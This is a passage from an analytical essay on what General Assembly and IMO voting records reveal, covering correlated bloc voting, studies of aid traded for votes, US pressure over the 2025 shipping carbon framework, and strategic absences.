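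Statisticians have a standard way to calculate the cost. Suppose that n voters are each right with probability p. If they are independent, the share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p) / n, which shrinks as n grows. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n votes are then only as good a guide as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

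With 193 states and r = 0.1, the effective number is 193 / 20.2, or about 10. Adding more states would hardly increase it, because it cannot exceed 1 / r.

It would take little coordination to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose that the EU's 27 members always vote as one bloc, the African Group's 54 members always vote as another, and the other 112 states decide independently. The average correlation across all pairs of states is then just under 0.1. When votes come in solid blocs, the effective number of independent judgments is n² divided by the sum of the squared bloc sizes, counting an independent state as a bloc of one.

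The table gives this number for several cases, along with the probability that a majority is right, assuming that p is 0.55 and that a bloc's common vote is no more reliable than one member's.

| How the 193 states vote | Effective number of votes | Probability of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 193 | 0.92 |
| EU as one, the rest independently | 42 | 0.64 |
| EU as one, African Group as one, the rest independently | 10 | 0.57 |
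| Five blocs of equal size | 5 | 0.59 |
| Group of 77 as one, the rest independently | 2 | 0.55 |

The EU's bloc vote alone does surprisingly large damage. On average, the other 166 states favour the right option by only about 17 votes, so the EU's 27 votes usually reverse the result when they are wrong. The Group of 77 has an outright majority of the Assembly, and if it voted as one, the other 59 states could not change the result. Five equal blocs do slightly better than an Assembly made up of the EU, the African Group and 112 independent states, despite a lower effective number, because none of the five can dominate. The effective number is a useful guide to how much information the votes contain, but the result also depends on how those votes are divided among blocs.

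These figures depend heavily on p, the probability that each state is right. If p is 0.6, EU discipline lowers the chance of a correct majority from 0.998 to 0.88. At 0.7 it makes practically no difference, because the other states are almost certain to outvote a mistaken EU. So blocs do the most harm on hard questions, where each government's judgment is only a little better than a guess.

Researchers can't estimate r from the voting record alone, because r is the correlation between votes given which option is right, meaning a tendency to be wrong together. States that all vote for a good resolution because each has seen that it is good are not correlated in this sense. To measure r, a researcher would need many votes on which the right answer later became known, and Assembly resolutions rarely have such answers. A researcher therefore can't calculate the effective number of independent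 judgments from a cohesion of 97 percent.

### When a bloc pools what its members know

Defenders of blocs can object that a common vote may be more reliable than one member's, since a group that meets every morning might pool its members' judgments as a small jury does. Lijphart thought blocs perform "a necessary and often very desirable function", and Chelotti and colleagues describe dozens of EU working parties in which officials exchange information and learn how other governments see a problem. A ministry with two people working on tax may reach a much better judgment after hearing from 26 others.

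Suppose each of the EU's 27 members forms its own view, which is right with probability 0.55, and the majority view becomes the common vote. By Condorcet's arithmetic, the common vote is right with probability 0.70. If the other 166 states vote independently, each also right with probability 0.55, the Assembly is right with probability 0.76. That compares with 0.64 if the common vote is only as reliable as a single state's view, and 0.92 if all 193 states vote independently.

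The bloc votes as if it were unanimous, which limits the benefit of pooling. If its members split 15 to 12, the Assembly records 27 votes to 0, and the evidence from the 12 dissenting judgments is lost. By Bayes' rule, a verdict that is right 70 percent of the time deserves about as much weight as four independent votes that are each right 55 percent of the time, but the EU's verdict counts as 27 votes. The common vote would have to be right about 90 percent of the time to bring the Assembly's accuracy back to 92 percent.

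A bloc might employ experts whom no member could afford alone, or its members might share their evidence as well as their conclusions, so that one government with decisive information could persuade the rest. Pooling also works better if all the states belong to blocs of similar size. Five equal blocs reach the right decision with probability 0.88 if each adopts its members' majority view, compared with 0.59 if each follows only one member. When equal blocs pool their members' views in this way, no bloc's verdict gets more weight than another's, so most of the loss from bloc voting disappears.

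But the benefit depends on members having evidence of their own, which they don't have if they all wait for the same large country to speak first. They also have to report it honestly, and Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example of cautious and less cautious jurors shows how differing aims can prevent that. Finally, the group has to decide on the merits, and telling a government that it is blocking consensus puts pressure on it without adding evidence.

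Even a well-run meeting makes the published votes harder to interpret, because the record shows 27 votes on the same side whether the 12 members in the minority were persuaded or merely outvoted. If they were persuaded, all 27 votes reflect what the governments now believe, but they aren't 27 independent judgments. If they were outvoted, their votes reflect a decision they think is wrong.

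## Aid in exchange for votes: what the studies find

Governments outside a bloc can also press a state to vote their way, and some can offer aid in return. Researchers have studied whether aid buys UN votes since at least the early 1970s, when they examined whether American and Soviet aid had affected votes on admitting Communist China. They still disagree, mainly because aid and agreement can go together for several reasons. A donor may be paying for votes, or it may prefer to help governments that already agree with it.

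The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn what governments think. Suppose the United States opposes a text and wants aid recipients to help defeat it.

| What happened | Government's view of the text | Recorded position | Aid the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sold its vote | In favour | No | Up |
| The government voted as it thought, and Washington rewarded it | Against | No | Up |
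| The government sold its absence | In favour | Absent | Up |
| The delegate was ill, and aid rose for other reasons | In favour | Absent | Up |

Voting records and aid figures don't show whether a government sold its vote or was rewarded for voting as it already wanted to, although governments in these two positions disagree about the text. It is just as hard to tell whether an absence was bought. Under simple majority rule, an absence helps the buyer half as much as a switched vote, because it takes one vote from the other side without adding one to the buyer's. But it may be much easier for the seller, since a small state that misses a vote doesn't have to explain to its bloc why it voted no.

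### The value of a Security Council seat

The clearest evidence that a donor pays for influence comes from the Security Council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate among member states for two-year terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) asked whether developing countries received more aid while they held one of these seats. Their data on American aid run from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country with itself in other years, so that countries that always receive a lot of aid and often serve on the Council would not distort the result.

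The study found that American aid rose by 59 percent when a country joined the Council, or about $16 million a year for a typical developing country. The estimate is imprecise (it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level), but the timing makes it more persuasive. The percentages below are converted from the study's estimates and compare aid in each year with the country's usual level.

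| Year | American aid compared with the usual level |
|---|---|
| Year before election to the Council | 4% lower |
| Year of election | 52% higher |
| First year of service | 55% higher |
| Second year of service | 104% higher |
| First year after leaving | 22% higher |
| Second year after leaving | 16% higher |

Kuziemko and Werker considered two explanations other than vote-buying. A Security Council seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, but then the extra aid should continue after the country leaves. Or a country might be growing more influential, which would help it win both a seat and more aid. In that case aid should already be rising before the election, and there would be no reason for it to drop two years later. UN rules bar retiring members from immediate re-election, so the date a country leaves doesn't depend on its aid or reputation.

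"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" also compares busy years with quiet ones, measured by the number of *New York Times* articles mentioning the Security Council. Members received nearly 170 percent more American aid than usual in the busiest third of years, and nothing extra in the quietest third. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they can't know what crises will arise during their terms. Cameroon and Angola, for instance, could not have known they would be on the Council when the United States was seeking support for invading Iraq in 2003.

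The 170 percent should not be taken too literally, because the size of the effect depends heavily on how one treats years without aid. Kuziemko and Werker used the logarithm of aid, and since zero has no logarithm, they entered those years as $1. A country that goes from nothing to $1 million then counts as a millionfold increase. When they dropped the years without aid, the gain in busy years fell to about 40 percent, and members in quiet years received about 41 percent less than usual. A seat still seems to bring more aid when the Council matters more.

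Development aid from UN agencies followed a similar but weaker pattern. Of the five largest agencies, only the children's fund, UNICEF, showed a clear effect, with a 63 percent increase for members serving in busy years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and Kuziemko and Werker infer that the United States was using the agency as a second channel.

A resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members always need at least four rotating members, and a government that wants the Council's approval for a war would rather have fifteen votes than nine. These facts help explain why governments pay so much for rotating members' votes, even though each rotating member has little power by one standard measure, the Shapley–Shubik index. In this index, members join a coalition in random order, and a member's power is the share of orderings in which its vote makes the coalition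 a winning one. Each permanent member has 19.6 percent of the power and each rotating member has less than 0.2 percent.

The study's main limitation here is that it measures aid rather than votes. Kuziemko and Werker say they can't observe how a member would have voted without the money. Most Council resolutions pass unanimously, and sponsors usually know the result before they call a vote. The failed effort to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote. So the study gives good evidence that the United States spends more on countries whose votes it needs, but it doesn't show how many of those countries changed their votes.

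### Cash that a government can spend freely

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and concluded that American aid induces governments to vote with the United States in the General Assembly. Their main innovation was to separate types of aid, and they found that the effect came mostly from general budget support, which goes straight into a government's budget, and from untied grants, which the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods.

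One would expect this if governments were selling votes. A finance minister can use budget support for almost anything, including helping the government stay in power. A donor-run vaccination programme may do more good, but it gives the minister less to spend.

Their statistical method uses instrumental variables to try to separate the effect of aid on votes from the effect of votes on aid. These are things that change how much aid a country receives but have no other way of affecting its votes. If aid that varies for such outside reasons still goes with a change in voting, the aid probably caused the change. This inference depends on finding instruments that meet that condition, and almost anything that makes Washington more generous to a country might also affect relations between the two governments in other ways, and so affect votes independently of the aid.

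The same analysis found no comparable pattern for the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies. This counts somewhat against the idea that aid and votes merely reflect friendly relations, since France and Japan also have friendly relations with other countries. It could also mean that the others had less need to buy votes. A shift towards the United States is also easier to detect, because it is alone or nearly alone on many Assembly votes, while most of the G7 often vote with one another.

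### The American list of important votes

American law has openly connected aid with UN votes since the 1980s, and Carter and Stone (2014) write in *Democracy and Multilateralism* that "buying votes is official policy." The State Department first published its *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations* in 1984, covering the votes of 1983. Congress soon also required the department to identify the votes most important to American interests, and told the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to consider each country's record on them when paying out aid.

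Carter and Stone began with the fact that democracies sided with the United States on 41 percent of the important votes, while other countries did so on only 29 percent. The difference may arise because democracies share values or because the United States puts more pressure on them.

To separate these explanations, they modelled each vote as a game with two moves. An aid recipient votes with or against the United States, which then decides whether to reward or punish it. In simplified form, the recipient does better by voting with the United States if

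D + rR + qC > 0

Here D is how much the government would prefer to vote with the United States if no aid were at stake, and it is negative if the government would rather oppose. R is the value of a reward and r the chance of getting one after voting with Washington. C is the cost of a punishment and q the chance of suffering one after voting against. D therefore represents preferences, R and C represent how vulnerable the government is to pressure, and r and q represent how credible the pressure is. (All of this belongs to the S term in the earlier account of a government's payoffs, except for D, which combines its other reasons.)

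Nobody observes these quantities directly, so Carter and Stone estimated them. They first estimated r and q for each kind of country from what the United States did after past votes. They then used those probabilities to estimate the preferences and vulnerability that best explain how recipients voted. Their data cover 136 countries over 17 years, with aid measured from 1985 to 2001.

Aid counted as a reward or a punishment only when it ended up well above or below the level predicted from earlier payments and from what Congress had committed. By this test, recipients were punished in 4.6 percent of the cases in which they voted against the United States and rewarded in 7 percent of the cases in which they voted with it.

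On texts that the United States opposed, the model gives these results for different kinds of recipient, with other characteristics held at typical values:

| Recipient | Chance of reward for agreeing | Chance of punishment for disagreeing | Chance of voting with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly autocratic | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| In between | 7% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Democratic | 14% | 8% | 10% |

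If a reward and a punishment are each worth $10 million to the recipient, the prospect of them is worth about $2.2 million to a democracy and $600,000 to an autocracy. A democracy therefore needs a stronger objection before it will vote against the United States. Yet democracies agreed with the United States slightly less often than countries between democracy and autocracy did. Carter and Stone infer that democracies' underlying preferences are more opposed to American positions, probably because their voters dislike American policy on issues such as Israel and Cuba.

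The United States relied more on punishment in the quarter of important votes where it supported the text. A democracy that voted against the United States had a more than 16 percent chance of losing aid, and more than 99 percent of democracies voted with it. Right-leaning governments were less likely to be targets of punishment, and the model predicts that poor right-leaning democracies would vote against the United States more often. This is hard to explain by sympathy alone, because one would expect right-leaning governments to be friendlier to Washington than left-leaning ones.

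Carter and Stone suggest that the United States puts more pressure on democracies because Congress dislikes giving money to dictators. The dictators who do receive a lot therefore tend to be ones Washington badly needs, such as Egypt's Hosni Mubarak. They know it would be absurd for Washington to cut off their aid over a symbolic vote, but a democracy of no strategic importance can't be so confident.

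If this is right, agreement among democracies is weaker evidence of shared judgment than it looks. But the estimate that democracies' preferences are more hostile is not statistically significant. If aid varied only by chance, about 2.5 percent of payments should fall above the predicted range and 2.5 percent below it, so many of the coded rewards and punishments are probably ordinary fluctuations. The study also leaves out absences and counts abstentions as disagreement, so a government that Washington had persuaded to abstain instead of voting yes would appear not to have changed its position.

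Carter and Stone's two country examples are not very convincing either. They find that the United States rewarded or punished Pakistan in nine of its eleven democratic years but in only one of the other seven. But in 1990 the United States stopped most aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear weapons programme, regardless of how it voted in the Assembly. They also describe a cut in aid to Nicaragua in 1992 as punishment for its votes. That year, members of Congress held up aid to Nicaragua because the Sandinistas still controlled the army and police, and because Americans wanted compensation for confiscated property, so the UN votes may have had little to do with the cut.

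### A second look at the same data

*Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2020) re-estimates Carter and Stone's model and finds that almost none of its main results hold.

Each year has many important votes, but a country's aid, income and type of government are the same for all of them. Chiou and colleagues say that treating every vote as a separate observation therefore makes the data look more than ten times as plentiful as they are. When they instead repeatedly sampled one vote from each year, the estimates became so uncertain that hardly any effect was statistically significant. Carter and Stone had foreseen the problem and reported that their key results held when they sampled one vote per country and year.

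The other objection is that something outside the model may affect both the vote and the aid. For example, Washington may send money before a vote to win over a doubtful government, which a model of later rewards and punishments leaves out. Chiou and colleagues allowed for hidden connections between the decisions. Their estimates of these connections are close to zero but very uncertain, so the smaller effective sample probably did more to change the results.

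Chiou and colleagues also report, tentatively, that autocracies are the recipients most sensitive to reward and punishment, which is the opposite of what Carter and Stone found. This may be due to a labelling mistake. The estimates listed for recipients are about as large as those Carter and Stone obtained for the United States, and those listed for the United States look more like estimates for recipients. If the labels are swapped, the one significant result about democracy means the United States is more likely to punish democracies, which supports Carter and Stone. The paper is a conference draft that Chiou and colleagues marked as incomplete, and they say their findings are not conclusive.

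The re-estimate makes it unwise to rely on Carter and Stone's ranking of which governments sell their votes most readily. It is much weaker evidence that no government sells its votes, because its margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero or large.

### Loans and Chinese finance

A patron can also reward a government through an organisation that the patron influences. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) both give rich countries more votes than poor ones, and the United States has the most. *Do the IMF and the World Bank Influence Voting in the UN General Assembly?* (Axel Dreher and Jan-Egbert Sturm, 2012) covers 188 countries from 1970 to 2008. Countries that took larger World Bank loans on near-commercial terms voted more often with the average G7 country, and so did countries with IMF programmes on such terms. For agreement with the United States,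 Dreher and Sturm found an effect of World Bank loans but not of IMF loans.

Other studies have examined whether votes affect loans. Carter and Stone cite work by Strom Thacker, who found that countries whose voting moved towards that of the United States became more likely to receive an IMF loan. They also cite a study in which countries received more World Bank loans while they sat on the Security Council, much as Kuziemko and Werker found for aid.

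Sincere agreement is a more plausible explanation for the link between aid and votes when the aid is a loan than when it is a cash grant. A government that turns to the IMF in a crisis has often just taken office or replaced its finance minister. The new officials may hold views closer to the G7's on trade and debt, which could explain both the loan and the votes.

China's lending and aid raise the same problem. Axel Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Apples and Dragon Fruits*, found that Chinese aid in the strict sense (grants and cheap loans) to African countries from 2000 to 2013 went disproportionately to those that voted with China at the UN, while loans on commercial terms followed China's economic interests. This suggests that China uses aid to support friendly governments. But African countries and China mostly voted alike anyway, often on texts from the Group of 77,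 so aid isn't needed to explain the typical African vote with China. The doubtful cases are votes on China's own conduct, where a government's view of the matter may conflict with its hopes for Chinese funding.

### Whales

The International Whaling Commission is a useful place to look for bought votes because it deals with one subject, in which many of its members have no obvious interest. Any state can join, and the members include landlocked Mongolia and Mali.

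The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan spent decades trying to lift the ban, which would take three quarters of the votes cast, and gave aid to several small Caribbean, Pacific and African states that joined the commission and voted with it. Jonathan Strand and John Tuman (2012), in *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization*, found that Japanese aid was associated with voting on Japan's side. Christian Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, found that switching to the pro-whaling side was associated with more aid from Japan. This is better evidence than a comparison of different countries, because a lasting friendship with Japan can't explain why a country's aid changes when it switches sides.

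The evidence still doesn't show whether governments changed their minds before or after they were promised aid. Several Caribbean governments say they support the sustainable use of marine resources and worry that a ban on whaling could set a precedent for fishing. A government that holds those views would vote with Japan even without aid.

In 2000 Dominica voted with Japan against a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific, and its environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned. He said that the cabinet had agreed to abstain and that Japan had used its aid to get its way. The Japanese government has always denied buying votes, although one of its senior fisheries officials, Masayuki Komatsu, said in 2001 that Japan had to rely on diplomacy and aid to win support for its position. If Martin's account is right, Dominica's vote did not reflect its cabinet's decision. His direct testimony about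 what the government had intended is better evidence about a particular vote than any statistical study of the Assembly provides.

The commission's voting rules also affect what a patron gets for its money. Lifting the ban and creating a sanctuary both require three quarters of the votes, so with 66 members voting, Japan needed 50 votes to lift the ban but only 17 to block a new sanctuary. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a simple majority, 33 votes to 32, for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, so a single sold vote would have been enough to produce that majority. The declaration had no legal effect, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

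### The case that aid buys nothing

In *Does U.S. Foreign Assistance Elicit Support for U.S. Policy?* (1999), Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, compared aid with votes on contested texts and found no sign that the same American policy worked. In 1998, countries that received American aid voted with the United States 43 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for countries that received none. Three quarters of the 128 recipients opposed the United States on most votes. India received $144 million that year and voted against the United States 81 percent of the time.

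These averages can't show that aid has no effect, because recipients are very different from non-recipients, which include most of America's rich allies. Suppose poor countries would agree with the United States 38 percent of the time without aid and 43 percent with it. Aid would then raise agreement by five points, but recipients would still agree less often than countries like Britain or Canada. Schaefer also gave every contested vote the same weight, although Washington has little reason to spend money on most of them.

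Schaefer's figures do show that any effect of aid is modest, since most recipients still voted against the donor most of the time. His explanation is that states vote according to their interest in the issue, and that the United States had rarely cut a country's aid for opposing it. Carter and Stone cite a 1991 study by Charles Kegley and Steven Hook, which covered the years just after Congress linked aid to important votes and also found little change in how recipients voted.

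Aid and votes could be connected without aid changing any votes, if donors such as the United States give more to friends that would have voted with them anyway. Those votes could still be read as judgments, because rewarding a sincere vote does not make it less sincere. This explanation fits the Chinese evidence well but the Security Council evidence badly, since countries don't become friends of the United States for exactly the two years of a Council term. It also doesn't easily explain why budget support should matter more than other aid, unless friends receive their aid in that form.

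The results of Byungwon Woo and Eunbin Chung (2018), as summarised by Chiou and colleagues, fit it even less well. After the Cold War, countries whose voting had moved away from the United States tended to receive more American aid. Woo and Chung see this aid as an attempt to win those countries back. A donor with limited money has good reason to do this, because it gains nothing by paying a country that already votes with it reliably. But if some donors pay reliable supporters and others pay wavering countries, or if one donor does both, the two patterns can cancel out. A simple comparison could then show no average relation between aid and votes even if donors were buying many votes.

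Taken together, the studies make it likely that American aid has changed some votes, mainly on texts that Washington cared about, and unlikely that it has changed most of them. Even a few bought votes can make a small group of votes hard to interpret. Imagine that 100 aid recipients vote on a text the United States opposes, and 12 of them vote against it. If 4 of the 12 sold their votes, an observer who doesn't know which should give each one a two-thirds chance of being sincere. The 88 who declined to support Washington are more believable on this point, because they gave up a possible reward. (They may still have been following a bloc.)

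### Aid and votes after USAID

American aid is now much smaller and more explicitly linked to UN votes. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, cancelled a large share of aid programmes, and closed USAID that July, moving what remained to the State Department.

The Heritage Foundation (2024) attributed the weak relation between American aid and UN votes to the lack of conditions on the aid, and argued that the government should attach some. It said the United States had given out more than $110 billion between 2020 and 2023 without considering how the recipients voted, and contrasted this with China's practice. It also cited a 2016 law that makes it American policy to "strongly consider" a country's UN voting before entering into any agreement with it.

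In February 2025, members of the House of Representatives introduced a much stricter bill, the United Nations Voting Accountability Act. It would end aid to any country that agreed with the United States on less than half of the recorded votes in the latest UN session. The Lobby News' *United Nations Voting Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as introduced but not passed. Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a Senate version in June. Congress.wiki's *United Nations Voting Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) describes that version as also covering military training and contributions through multilateral organisations. A country could be exempted only if the Secretary of State found that its leadership and policies had fundamentally changed.

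A threshold like this would distort the voting record most among countries not far below it, on subjects that matter little to them. In *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Schaefer (2026) reports that countries have agreed with the United States on an average of about 35 percent of contested Assembly votes over the past 40 years. With 95 recorded votes in a year, as in 2024, a country at that average would agree on 33 and need 48 to keep its aid. It would have to change 15 votes, and would sensibly choose the texts it cared least about. A country that agreed on only 10 votes might not try, and one that already agreed on 60 would have no reason to change.

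Congress has so far required only that the Secretary of State consider a country's UN voting record, and its support for giving Taiwan observer status in international organisations, when allocating aid. The requirement is in an appropriations law that took effect in February 2026. The Secretary could consider the record and then ignore it, so the law's effect depends on what recipients expect him to do. In his testimony, Schaefer said that the United States had rarely linked aid to votes, but that the new requirement could win support if the government used it properly. The House's draft for the following year keeps UN votes among the factors that decide economic aid, along with cooperation on migration and other American priorities, according to the Foundation for Middle East Peace's *FY27 NSRP Approps bill* (2026).

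The cuts may have weakened the threat to withdraw aid, though. A government that has already lost its American programmes has less to lose by voting against Washington, and one that expects further cuts however it votes has little reason to vote with Washington. Threats of tariffs and visa bans don't depend on an aid budget.

The United States also sought support for the new aid policy itself. On 15 April 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats around the world to ask governments to back a "trade over aid" declaration at the UN, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration to lobby allies to support 'trade over aid' push*, which drew on a copy seen by Reuters. The diplomats were to raise it at the highest appropriate level and collect signatures by 20 April. The cable included talking points and the full text, and described the initiative as a way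 to promote "America First" values and create opportunities for American companies.

Nothing in the report indicates that Rubio offered aid for signatures or threatened to withdraw it. He may not have needed to, because the governments his diplomats approached knew that the United States was deciding which aid programmes to keep, and that a law passed ten weeks earlier required him to consider how they voted at the UN. Many of them may also believe, as many economists do, that trade does more for poor countries than aid. But five days is very little time for a government to study a declaration on development policy, so some may have signed mainly because the United States was asking.

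## What open ballots, threats, absence and consensus do to the record

A government can reward or punish another for its vote only if it can see the vote. A recorded vote makes this easy. It is harder when a state stays away, when an assembly adopts a text without voting, or when the ballot is secret, and these also make it harder for outsiders to learn what governments think.

### Threats over a shipping rule

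The best recent example of pressure on an open vote is from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. In 2023 its members unanimously set a goal of net-zero emissions from ships by or around 2050. Their plan, the Net-Zero Framework, would limit the greenhouse gases a ship may emit per unit of energy and charge ships that exceed the limit. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, the charges would start at $100 a tonne and reach $380 for ships that missed even the more lenient of two targets. The money would reward low-emission ships and help developing countries.

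In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* reports that the United States had left the talks midway and that Saudi Arabia, which opposed the plan, called for the vote. A meeting in October was due to adopt the framework formally. Unlike most General Assembly resolutions, it would then bind shipowners and cost them money, so governments had reason to care about the outcome as well as the record.

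In August four members of the American cabinet said the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the IMO adopted the framework, according to E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax*. On 10 October three of them said they were considering sanctions, higher port fees and a ban on some ships entering American ports, as well as visa restrictions and other measures against the nations that supported the framework (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*).

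A threat against states that vote in favor, like any side payment, can influence them whether or not the vote is close. Under such a threat, a state that wants the framework and expects it to pass does best to withhold its own vote and let other states pass it. If enough states reason this way, the framework fails.

American officials also applied pressure in private, as nine diplomats described to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. An Asian ambassador heard that his country's sailors would no longer be able to go ashore in American ports, and Caribbean diplomats heard that the United States might bar them from entering. Eight European envoys, officials and observers confirmed to Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues (2025), in *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, that delegates had reported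 personal threats, and one official mentioned threats to relatives' visas. The American government denied threatening or intimidating diplomats personally, but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal and had told governments about possible visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions.

Unlike a penalty on a country, a personal threat may put a great deal at stake for the delegate and very little for the government. A delegate who gives in may therefore cast a vote that reflects neither the government's judgment nor its interests. Many delegates were voting on instructions from their capitals, so it is unknown how many were free enough to do this.

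On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on the framework. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, taking up a delay Singapore had first proposed. Procedural motions come first under the IMO's rules, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, so the states voted by roll call on the delay. They approved it by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, and eight other states did not attend, as Lloyd's List reports. The motion would have failed if four of the 57 had voted the other way.

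### How much the threats explain

Comparing the two tallies is a poor way to measure the change since April, because the October vote was on a different question and 127 states voted or abstained, compared with 103 in April. But at least 14 of the framework's 63 supporters in April did not vote against the delay in October, since only 49 states did.

China, India, Kenya and Panama were among the states that supported the framework in April and then voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, according to Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025). By abstaining, Greece and Cyprus broke with the European Union's common position.

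Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, abstained in April because it thought the framework too weak. In October its climate minister gave the framework "reluctant support" and called the delay unacceptable. The April tally does not distinguish Vanuatu's abstention from that of a government that thought the framework too strict.

The timing of the switches fits the threats well. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries. But both sides had reasons to exaggerate the effect, since American officials wanted credit for a victory and supporters of the framework could blame coercion for their defeat. Researchers at University College London (UCL) first took the switches as evidence that the threats had worked, in a statement carried by India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. After another week of talks they were more cautious,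 and their account in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions* called American and Saudi pressure central but the full explanation "difficult to decompose".

Some governments worried about costs. Dominica's ambassador feared that higher shipping charges would raise prices on an island that imports much of what it uses, and Papua New Guinea's delegate wanted to know how the IMO would share out the money. Tristan Smith, a UCL professor who supports the framework, called such worries "very legitimate". His group had estimated that the cost of transporting traded goods could rise by about 5 percent in 2028 and by at least 20 percent by 2035. These concerns predated October, but the April vote had only approved the plan in principle, and a government might approve a draft and still hesitate to adopt it.

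Others may have voted for delay to save the framework. Adoption needs a two-thirds majority, according to Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*, which would have been 71 of the 106 states that voted yes or no on the delay. A narrow win might not have lasted either. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year*, and by October states with well over half had stopped supporting the framework. A government that thought the framework right could therefore have sincerely preferred a year's delay to a defeat. (Brazil's delegate thought that a delay would amount to rejection anyway.)

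A State Department official offered another explanation, that American and Saudi opposition had helped states with reservations to vote against the plan. If so, some of the April votes were the less honest ones, because those states had gone along with a majority they disagreed with. This is plausible for a few governments, but a government that had only been waiting for permission to object would probably have done so without threats.

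The next meeting, in spring 2026, gives a rough test, because there was less American and Saudi pressure. The states did not vote on the framework, but the UCL group counted the positions they took in speeches. Its readout, *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, reports that 59 states accepted the framework as the basis for further work, including five that had voted for the delay and ten that had abstained or taken no position. Two states had moved the other way, and 25 that had voted in October now took no position. However, the readout's breakdown adds up to only 51 supporters. *Progress with Net Zero Framework*, from IFSMA, a federation of ship captains' associations, counts 55 states for the framework and 51 for reopening or weakening it.

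If fear of Washington fully explained the votes for delay, more than five of the 57 states might have returned. But Washington had not withdrawn its threats, and a state that expected another roll call had good reason to keep quiet. Most likely, pressure decided the October result, since four votes were enough to change it, but many of the other votes for delay had additional or different causes. The 49 votes against the delay are easier to interpret, at least outside the European Union, because those governments defied a public threat.

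The committee met again in December 2026 but did not vote on the framework. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said forcing a decision that harmed unity could complicate later work. The states agreed instead on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists China, the EU, Brazil and small island states among those that still back the original framework. China's 2025 vote for the delay is therefore poor evidence that it opposed the framework.

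### Staying away

Coggins and Morse (2022) argue in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* that many absences from General Assembly votes have political causes, though diplomats also miss votes because they are ill or have another meeting. In March 2014, when the Assembly voted on a resolution affirming Ukraine's territorial integrity after Russia annexed Crimea, 100 states voted yes, 11 voted no, 58 abstained and more than 20 were absent. Israel, one of the absent states, blamed a strike at its foreign ministry, but American officials didn't accept the excuse.

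Some absent states have lost the right to vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote if it owes two years' dues or more, unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Coggins and Morse linked nearly half of all absences to this process. Because these absences reflect a government's finances, they are not evidence of its view of the text.

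One test for deliberate absence is whether a state missed one vote but cast another on the same day. An analysis of 2,436 recorded votes from 1990 to 2021 found that on average about six states per vote, or 3 percent of the membership, met this test. Since about 10 percent of all possible votes are missing, roughly three in ten absences count as strategic by this measure.

A state under pressure from two sides can attract less attention by missing a vote than by abstaining. An abstention is public, and newspapers often list the states that abstained but rarely mention those that didn't vote. A State Department official told researchers that he believed all five permanent members of the Security Council quietly encourage small countries under conflicting pressures to stay away.

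The American government's scoring gave states another reason to miss votes. For years, the State Department left absences out when it calculated how often each country voted with the United States. A country that agreed on four important votes out of ten would have scored 40 percent. If it skipped three of the six votes on which it disagreed, its score would have risen to four out of seven, or 57 percent. In 2022 the department began treating absences much like abstentions.

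The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an event. States without an American alliance were more likely to be strategically absent when Washington had marked a vote as important, and allies were less likely. The gap was widest among the poorest quarter of states, at about two percentage points.

When the United States voted yes and Russia voted no, the odds of a strategic absence rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. When the votes were reversed, the odds fell by a factor of about 1.3. This makes sense if the United States is doing the lobbying. When it supports a text, it would rather have a reluctant state stay away than publicly abstain, but when it opposes one, it wants other states to vote no with it. Abstentions did not follow this pattern, so governments don't seem to treat staying away as just another way to abstain.

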